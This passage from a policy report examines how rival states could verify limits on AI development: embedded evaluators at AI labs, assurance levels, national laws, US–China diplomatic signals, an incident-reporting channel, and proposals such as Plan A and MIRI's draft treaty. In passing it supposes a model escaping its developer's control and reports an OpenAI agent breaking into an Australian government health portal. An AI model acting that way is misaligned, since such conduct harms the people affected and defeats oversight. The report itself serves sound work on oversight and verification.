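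The rule on conversations would matter most if someone inside wanted to report a violation. OpenAI has approved a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to, and Apollo can ask for permission to speak to others. If anyone not on the list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. The whistleblower program that Baker and colleagues designed instead uses private meetings to hide who reported something.

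Other terms are more useful to a suspicious reader. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Apollo saying that OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will read them without redactions. States could copy this by having a joint commission receive the full report and publish a shorter version.

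### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models in the early 2026 pilot. METR also names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies with which it has tried out risk assessments. There is less public evidence for xAI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists it among the companies that have provided access to and free use of their models, which is much less than letting evaluators work on site.

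METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and it marks these evaluations "No company involvement". It didn't need permission, because both developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. In one respect, this gives outsiders more access than any of the American agreements do. An American government laboratory can examine the internals of a published Chinese model without asking, while a Chinese laboratory can only send questions to most leading American models, if it can reach them at all.

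Published weights are a poor substitute for access to the developer, though. They do not show how the company trained the model, which safety tests it ran or what it is building next. Under a testing rule, B could repeat the test on the published model, but only after A had released it, which would be too late to prevent the release if the model failed.

### What the companies have said and signed

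Several of these arrangements began as public statements, the weakest grade of evidence. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, bound no company. Amodei's essay in September adopted its phrase and set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
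3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. He asks only for enough time to make models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm that companies have done so, not for a halt in training. Only the third step concerns rivals such as the United States and China. Amodei commits Anthropic only to the first step and warns that compliance with the third will be hard to verify. His plan therefore supports checks by outsiders in general but does not offer China a role in carrying them out.

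Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, wording that leaves room for almost any depth of access. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but considers the stronger promise made by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still unmet. This is a good reason to give signed texts more weight than statements, and to read closely what the texts require.

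Companies may also accept less outside access as a legal requirement than they allow voluntarily. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not have required evaluators to have a license, and that the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that would have overridden some state laws.

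### Access required by law

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can demand access through the model's online interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the starting date for these fines.

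The act reserves the closest scrutiny for models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the cap in the example of A and B. The power covers American and Chinese models if their developers offer them in Europe. A developer that keeps a model for its own use, or never sells it there, has much less reason to expect this scrutiny.

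American proposals would go further but are not law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to provide code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

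China reviews models before their public release. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion. Officials can also inspect a provider, which must then explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. The review concentrates on illegal and politically sensitive content. The measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a model being developed for secret research.

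These laws carry penalties, so they are stronger evidence than a company's promise. But the Chinese measures show only that Chinese developers open their models to their own government, and the American bill would require the same of American developers. The European law, by contrast, lets a foreign authority examine an American company's model. Developers accept this to keep access to a large market, much as the Gulf states accept American conditions to get chips.

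### Where current practice falls on the AAL scale

None of the arrangements comes with an official AI Assurance Level. The placements below are inferences from the definitions that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

| Arrangement | Closest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of published Chinese models | Below AAL-1 | Full access to the weights, but no internal information |
| Tests shortly before release, as for o3 | AAL-1 | Several versions of one model, but little about the company |
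| METR's pilot with four companies | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Internal models and raw reasoning, but only for a month |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Internal tests and records, but selected by OpenAI and only for six weeks |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | AAL-2, on a narrow subject | Four months with training records and some staff |
| METR at Anthropic | AAL-2, on the subjects it has assessed | Interviews, internal data and records of computing use |

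Brundage and colleagues' forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of 2026 was roughly right for a few subjects at two companies. METR's current arrangement at Anthropic is the most likely to reach AAL-3. But an AAL-3 audit lasts several years, and the arrangement was less than two months old in early December.

The gap between the two levels matters a great deal to B because an AAL-2 audit could miss an undisclosed training run. METR worked with data that Anthropic supplied, which was reasonable for studying the pace of research but would not satisfy a state looking for a run that the developer had left out of its records. An evaluator at one company would also learn nothing about a secret government project elsewhere in the country.

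The term "embedded evaluator" now covers both arrangements, though they also differ in intrusiveness. On the scale used earlier, METR's team at Anthropic scores 6, like other resident evaluators. Transluce's pilot scores about 4 because its staff are at OpenAI for only six weeks.

### Whether a rival's evaluators could get the same access

Nationality alone has not kept evaluators out. OpenAI let a British government institute test o3. Apollo Research began in London, and so did Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work with Anthropic. But Britain is an American ally, and the developers agreed to each of these evaluators. OpenAI can reject a Transluce employee over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, and an official from a rival state would probably raise all three concerns.

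Anthropic let METR see information that could speed up its competitors because it trusted METR not to pass it on, and then removed that information from the published report. Redaction keeps the information from readers, but the evaluator has already seen it. If B sent its own evaluator, that person would work for the party A most wants to keep its secrets from. Redacting the report afterward would be pointless, so A would have to restrict what the evaluator could see.

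The US government might also be able to forbid a visit that a company was willing to allow, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

The access that METR has received is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic or the American government would admit a Chinese evaluator. It is better evidence for an indirect arrangement, in which an evaluator that A trusts examines the developer and B receives only the conclusions. This would be a form of managed access, and METR's November assessment already takes this basic form, with a public conclusion, concealed evidence and a statement of how much the concealment matters. B could submit questions in advance and insist that the evaluator report which requests the developer refused, as Transluce plans to do.

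B would still have to trust the evaluator. Gyges already doubts METR's independence, and B, as a rival government, would have more reason to doubt an organization whose access depends on the company it examines. Each state could instead nominate several evaluators and let the other choose among them, under a contract that the developer could not end alone. No developer has agreed to such terms. The closest test may come if the European Commission uses its power to send experts it chooses to examine an American model.

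## What governments have said, signed and refused

The European Commission can examine an American model because developers accept European law to sell in Europe. The United States and China have no similar leverage over each other, so an agreement between them would depend on which checks each was willing to accept. Officials in both countries have often discussed the risks of AI and who should make the rules, but they have said very little about how either country would check on the other.

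Most of the official record falls into the weakest of the four grades of evidence, the public statement.

### The United States

Two American speeches at the United Nations in September 2025 seem to conflict. On September 23, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

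The two positions are compatible. Trump wanted to use AI to check compliance with a ban on biological weapons, and did not propose any check on AI itself. Kratsios clearly rejected an international body with power over AI, but two states can check each other without one, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Trump's speech suggests that the administration does not object in principle to international verification, although in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

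Trump himself repeated the refusal at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, saying the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His stated reason was that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

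At home, the American government examines AI models more closely than these speeches might suggest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several arrangements, all of them voluntary for the companies:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate advanced models.
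- Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting, to see whether they could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons.
- An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, for classified tests of a model's hacking ability.

The first two arrangements are already in operation, which is the strongest grade, but they are between a government and its own country's companies. Their secrecy also makes them less useful to a foreign verifier. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. Asia Society also reports that the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A government that did this would probably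 not let a Chinese evaluator examine an unreleased model.

### China

China's main official text on the subject is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan supports a leading role for the United Nations and lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. It also favors systems for testing and evaluating risks, and sharing information about threats. These aims would be compatible with a verification agreement, but the plan does not propose that countries check one another.

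Although China stresses sovereignty, which a government could cite to keep inspectors out, it belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have been visiting Chinese chemical plants since the late 1990s. China's preference for the UN could be a bigger obstacle in practice because the United States rejects central control by international bodies. A purely bilateral arrangement would avoid that dispute, but other countries might then have to rely on the two powers to police each other.

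President Xi Jinping has called several times for cooperation with the United States on AI safety. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and guard against misuse together. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the English version of the official readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

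A government could sincerely support human control as a goal and still refuse every check described so far. Xi's remarks therefore suggest that China is willing to talk, but give almost no indication of what it would let foreigners see.

The commerce ministry was much less friendly when it replied to Amodei's essay in September. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Besides a slowdown, Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. Xiang Ligang, one of three Chinese researchers the state newspaper Global Times interviewed, complained that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation was needed but advocated measures to hold China back.

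The ministry's reply is good evidence that Beijing dislikes a slowdown that comes with chip restrictions. But the ministry condemned the essay as a whole, so its reply does not show what Beijing thinks of outside evaluators or verification. China's clearest objection to a particular mechanism is still its regulator's complaint about tracking and shutdown functions in American chips.

The U.S. and Chinese governments each suspected that calls to slow down AI development would help the other. Trump described fears of AI catastrophe as a conspiracy to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to benefit the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Verification could ease this suspicion by giving each side evidence that the other was also slowing down, though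 neither government said so publicly.

### The incident channel of September 2026

The most concrete American offer came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on September 20, 2026. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. Bessent told reporters that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

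Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced an agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the two side by side:

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
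| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese version kept the ordinary term. The difference has no practical effect here, but it is a reason for caution when only one government describes what the leaders agreed.

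These terms contain no verification measures, so they give neither country a way to check a report. They also do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The agreed wording omits Bessent's threshold of a national security event. It also omits the sharing of information about AI risks and early warnings of threats, which officials had discussed in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

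Incident reports would score 2 on the intrusiveness scale used earlier, with one point for information and one for continuity. A chip registry also scores 2, but it would give B more assurance because inspectors could compare a sample of its entries with real chips. B has no comparable way to discover an incident that A chose not to report.

The channel could still help B judge A's honesty. Suppose B's intelligence agencies learn that one of A's models has escaped its developer's control. If A reports the incident promptly, B has a little more reason to believe A's other declarations, and if A stays silent, B has reason to doubt them. This works only for incidents that B can discover independently. A's government must also know about the incident, and the US government can't report what American companies haven't told it. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health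 portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age.

Washington and Moscow built similar channels before they agreed to verified limits on weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents. SALT I followed in 1972. That sequence is encouraging, though it doesn't show that the earlier steps made the treaty possible. A channel can also go unused when it is needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

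The AI dialogue has an unpromising precedent. American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society notes that the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and blames the lack of agencies with both technical capacity and authority over leading models.

The new channel belongs in the second grade, with signed voluntary commitments, because both governments published nearly the same terms and each can hold the other to them. This placement is slightly generous, since the governments made parallel announcements and did not sign an agreement. Evidence that the two countries had exchanged real incident reports would raise the channel to the strongest grade. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, under a separate plan from the same summit, the two militaries would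 sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but that China's one-page statement gave few details.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

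These descriptions differ in scope. If humans must take part in every military decision, an AI system could not choose a target by itself. If they must take part only in the decision to launch a major operation, a commander could approve the operation and leave the choice of targets to AI. A verifier would have to know which version applied before looking for violations.

The Chinese readout of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but does not mention military AI. The omission is not a denial, and the understanding fits China's earlier statements. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September summit, Asia Society called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. Bessent's version would extend the principle far beyond nuclear weapons, but the public knows it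 mainly from one American official's account.

Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese readout mentions any verification measures. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Harack and colleagues concluded that verification would be very difficult for AI-enabled weapons in general. It would be very difficult here too, because one country would have to see inside the other's military command systems. Even with that access, an officer who approved an AI system's recommendation within two seconds would count as involved.

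The Shenzhen understanding is therefore a public statement, the weakest grade. The two countries may have agreed easily because neither has to prove anything, so the understanding is poor evidence that they could agree on a rule with inspections.

### The Paris Call and other signatures

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The commitment is voluntary, and "where appropriate" seems to let each signatory decide that a test is unnecessary.

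The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American absence fits Trump's opposition to global rules, but it does not show whether his administration objected to outside testing, shared alerts or the idea of an international text. China's absence is harder to interpret because Beijing says it wants international cooperation and may prefer to pursue it through the UN.

Signatures on a declaration can be a misleading guide to which governments are open to oversight. At an earlier summit in Paris, in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. But Britain has a government institute that tests American models before release and has tried out hardware protections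 for a confidential evaluation. These arrangements are much stronger evidence of openness to oversight than a signature, at least for checks between friendly countries.

### The European Union

The European Union has gone further in law than any other government discussed here. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to evaluate models and requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to bring in independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta publicly refused.

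The AI Act is good evidence of what European governments will demand from companies. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not show whether those governments would accept verification of their own military computing.

### The United Nations

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. "Independent oversight" could mean anything from a committee that reads reports to inspectors in data centers. In 2023, Guterres favored an AI agency modeled on the IAEA but acknowledged that only member states could create one. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

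Member states have so far agreed only to a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The panel assesses research and has no power to inspect anything. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only civilian AI. A framework that gave an international body real control would conflict with the American position that Kratsios set out. Trump gave his speech in Shenzhen only four days before Guterres's appeal.

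### Official support for particular checks

Chip monitoring has the clearest official support of the checks a treaty might need. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification in advanced chips, to make sure they were not in "countries of concern". But this, like the license conditions for approved foreign data centers, would let the United States monitor chips it sells to others.

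This support may also have less effect on China over time. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy with licenses, because it was building its own chip industry.

Support for data center inspections is equally one-sided, because the American on-site reviews take place at approved data centers abroad. None of the Chinese or American statements described here endorses or rules out visits by the other country's inspectors.

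Joint research on verification would demand much less of the United States and China, but neither has given it clear official backing. The nearest examples involve partners or advisers. An international network of government AI institutes ran joint model-testing exercises in 2024 and 2025. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU and France, but not China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has examined verification in some detail, but it advises the Secretary-General and does not speak for member states. Trump's proposal on biological weapons would also require research into verification, though on a different problem.

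### How to read silence

A government's silence is weak evidence of what it will later accept. Stanciuc wrote on September 21 that Beijing had not said whether it accepted Bessent's proposal. The official Chinese account of the talks, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described candid and constructive exchanges but did not address the proposal. Yet within a week both governments had announced the channel.

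Washington was also silent at first. Asia Society noted that Beijing presented a new AI dialogue as a formal result of Trump's visit in May 2026, while the United States issued no matching statement. The White House announced the dialogue four months later. These two examples are not a fair sample, because cases where a government stays silent go unnoticed, but they show that counting silence as refusal would have been wrong twice in one year.

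Sometimes a government says nothing because it has not decided which agency should speak. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both the United States and China. The US agency CAISI knows how to test models but cannot license them or stop a release, while the security agencies have more power but less experience with such tests. In China, several regulators, ministries, security services and the armed forces have a stake, but no agency is clearly in charge of evaluating leading models. A government would struggle to endorse inspections without knowing which of its officials would deal with the inspectors.

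Asia Society expects progress to take at least one to two years and to produce several limited arrangements instead of a single arms-control treaty. It thinks the two governments will start with risks both already recognize, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Arms-control officials did not run the Geneva round for either country, so putting them in charge now would suggest more interest in verification.

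### Bargaining positions and unofficial talks

Governments also have reasons not to disclose everything they would accept. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how, in September, American and Chinese officials were discussing limits that Trump rejected in public. Trade negotiators may hold back a concession until they can trade it. Beijing most wants to renegotiate the American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but Trade Representative Jamieson Greer kept them out of the Manhattan talks. If China were prepared to admit inspectors in return for chips, it would have had no reason to say so.

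Public support can be equally misleading, because a government can endorse safety in general without agreeing to any particular check. Support is better evidence of what a government would accept when that government would bear the burden of the check. The United States supports tracking exported chips, but this puts most of the burden on foreign buyers. An American offer to list the country's own chips for Chinese officials would be far stronger evidence, as would a Chinese offer to declare its Huawei chips.

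Unofficial dialogues let experts explore such offers before their governments have to take a position. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers one such discussion, held at the Brookings Institution in October. In 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice and called for international research on verification, and experts from both sides have also written about it together in the paper by Shih and colleagues. Participants may brief officials afterward, so these talks can indicate which ideas would meet the least resistance. But the experts cannot commit their governments, so their agreement ranks below even an official statement.

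When the state-run Global Times gathers three researchers who all criticize Amodei, its choice of speakers probably reflects a view that Beijing is content to see published. This is weaker evidence of the government's position than the commerce ministry's own statements.

### The signals side by side

Governments have issued few clear refusals. The United States has rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies and says it opposes global regulation. China has objected to tracking and shutdown functions in American chips. Neither country has publicly endorsed or rejected mutual inspections, jointly built monitoring devices or joint research on verification.

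In the table, "empty" means that none of the statements, laws or arrangements discussed so far covers the mechanism. The Paris Call column applies to all its signatories, and the other columns exclude the Paris Call.

| Mechanism | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom | Paris Call signatories | UN Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite observation | In operation, by toleration | In operation, by toleration | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
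| Chip registry | Law, for some foreign buyers | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Location checks | Statement of support, for exported chips | Objection to American tracking | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| On-chip attestation and protected hardware | Empty | Objection to suspected backdoors in American chips | Empty | In operation, in one pilot with a company | Empty | Empty |
| Off-chip devices | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
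| Data center inspections | Law, for some foreign buyers | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Outside tests of models | In operation, by its own agencies | Law, for its own agencies | Law, including for foreign developers | In operation, with companies' consent | Signed, "where appropriate" | Empty |
| Incident reports | Agreed with China | Agreed with the United States | Law, for developers | Empty | Signed | Empty |
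| Joint verification research between rivals | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| International oversight body | Refusal of centralized control | Statement of support for UN leadership, without inspections | Empty | Empty | Empty | Statement of support for independent oversight |

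## Proposed combinations compared with those signals

Governments have been silent about most individual checks, and no single check could verify any of the three example rules. A and B would therefore have to agree on a combination. Four possible packages show how much more each would have to accept at every step:

1. Each state reports AI incidents and declares its large data centers, and the other checks the declarations with satellites and other outside observation.
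2. Each state keeps a chip registry, and inspectors from the other check a random sample of the chips.
3. Devices beside the chips record what declared sites do, and a neutral data center recomputes part of it.
4. Inspectors work in data centers permanently, and the agreement also limits AI research.

The ratings in the next two tables are inferences from the evidence above. The numbers in parentheses are totals on the intrusiveness scale, which runs from 0 to 8.

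| Package | Rule it could verify | Most intrusive element | Assurance | Time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports and declarations | A duty to declare large data centers | A list of sites, including military ones (2) | Moderate for the size of large sites; very low for their use | Almost ready |
| 2. Registry and inspections | A limit on the number of chips | Visits to data centers (3) | High for registered chips; low for chips nobody registered | Inspections could start at once; a full registry would take longer |
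| 3. Off-chip monitoring | A training cap or a required test, at declared sites | A rival's devices inside data centers (6) | Potentially high at declared sites; none elsewhere | One to three years, if development goes well |
| 4. Continuous inspection | A halt | Resident inspectors who read code and can block training (8) | High at monitored sites; low for small hidden clusters and research | At once if the chips stay off; years if they are to run |

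The third package has the least certain timetable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* expects the technology to take one to two years, while Scher and Thiergart estimated two to three years for devices that fit existing chips. Engineering progress so far suggests that the shorter estimate is optimistic. According to *Fides*, an open-source project to build a test version of a network tap, the hardware company Amodo graded 17 engineering tasks this approach requires. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track.

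The fourth package can start sooner only because inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's summary, concludes that a training pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Monitoring tools would let them turn back on, so work on the third package would also make the fourth much cheaper.

The strongest signals that anyone would accept the most intrusive element of each package are as follows:

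| Most intrusive element | United States | China | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sites | Reporting rules for some foreign buyers of chips; no offer to list its own sites | None | Some publish similar information voluntarily |
| Visits to data centers | On-site reviews of approved data centers abroad | None for AI, but it admits inspectors to chemical plants | None |
| A rival's monitoring devices | None | None, and it objects to suspected backdoors in American chips | None, apart from a confidential test with a friendly government |
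| Resident inspectors who can block training | Opposition to global rules | None | METR's team at Anthropic, which cannot block anything |

American support for the first two packages applies only to other countries' data centers. The third has almost no support from anyone, although it is the only one of the four designed to verify a training cap while data centers keep running normally. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. These employees want verification tools, but they have not necessarily agreed to a Chinese tap on their companies' networks. IFP recommends that American officials use their dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

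### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a deal between the United States and China is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents it as a story in which the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the deal rather than predicting it, but intends the story's account of the deal's effects as a prediction.

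Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author contributed to the plan but speaks only for himself, describes three steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and send auditors to the companies that design and make them.
2. They locate existing chips. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the chipmakers' customer records help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent.
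3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, called whitesites, where each country's auditors can confirm that the monitoring equipment is installed and intact.

Companies would keep training and selling AI under a capability limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the most talented humans and use it to work on making superintelligence safe. All AI research would be public. The countries would also enter what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each could destroy the other's AI computing but would lose its own in return. Plan A would score at least 7 on the intrusiveness scale, which does not count the threat of destruction.

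The 98.5 percent target is ambitious. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a million chips, or 5 percent, might remain unaccounted for even after further research. Two governments with access to sales records and factories should do better than outside researchers, but nobody has shown that they could reach the target.

Even if they succeeded, 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed. Plan A would therefore be a poor way to verify the cap in the example of A and B. It depends instead on how long a hidden project would need to build AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates this would take more than a decade, because everyone else would have far more computing power.

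In the story, Washington agrees because AI is moving too fast for it to control, and slowing down alone would let China catch up. China has similar fears and is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither has to trust the other, since the deal is designed to benefit each side even if the other cheats as much as it can. Astral Codex Ten adds that joint control of chips would tighten existing restrictions and let both countries take part in the audits. Joint auditing would be a large change because China has no part in today's American export controls and would have auditors in factories that supply Nvidia.

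*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, doubts that China would see itself as losing. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but thought that the United States would then have more. That may be true, but Plan A needs both countries to sign, so both must have a reason to do so at the same time.

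The critique's other main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company comes close to building AI that learns on the job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives way. The critique argues that governments would hesitate to let a rival cripple their economy without first agreeing how to resolve such disputes. In a nuclear standoff, radar can confirm that missiles are in the air, but judging whether an AI project has become dangerous would depend on experts who often disagree. The author answered that muddling through with better information would still improve on the present, and invited proposals for a better procedure.

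Optical taps also raise a privacy problem because they would let governments read most AI traffic. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the claim that chip tracking would create a "global panopticon". Knowing where chips are is much less intrusive than reading what passes through them, but the panopticon critique is mainly about the reading. Plan A's author replied that the plan would still work if far more AI use were private, which suggests that negotiators could drop part of this surveillance.

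### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, is much stricter. It sets limits by the number of operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | None |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | A report in advance with all code and data; approved methods only; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
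| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Further training of existing models would have a lower limit, 10²³ operations. The ban would begin at a hundredth of the cap in the example of A and B. Some models available in 2025 had already passed that threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the usual 40 percent of peak speed, a training run on 16 H100s would take two and a half years to reach the prohibited size, but only nine days to reach the size that requires approval. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips, mainly to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Chips would have to stay off if inspectors could not verify their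 use.

The limits on research are there because any compute cap weakens as researchers find ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. Some single advances save much more, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, the draft would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out whether they were still doing it.

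The draft also has a clearer decision procedure than Plan A. The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, so if they disagreed about loosening a limit, the limit would stay. But either country's inspectors could refuse to approve a run in the middle range. A Chinese inspector in an American data center could therefore block a training run a thousand times smaller than today's largest. A government that rejects global AI rules is very unlikely to accept that now.

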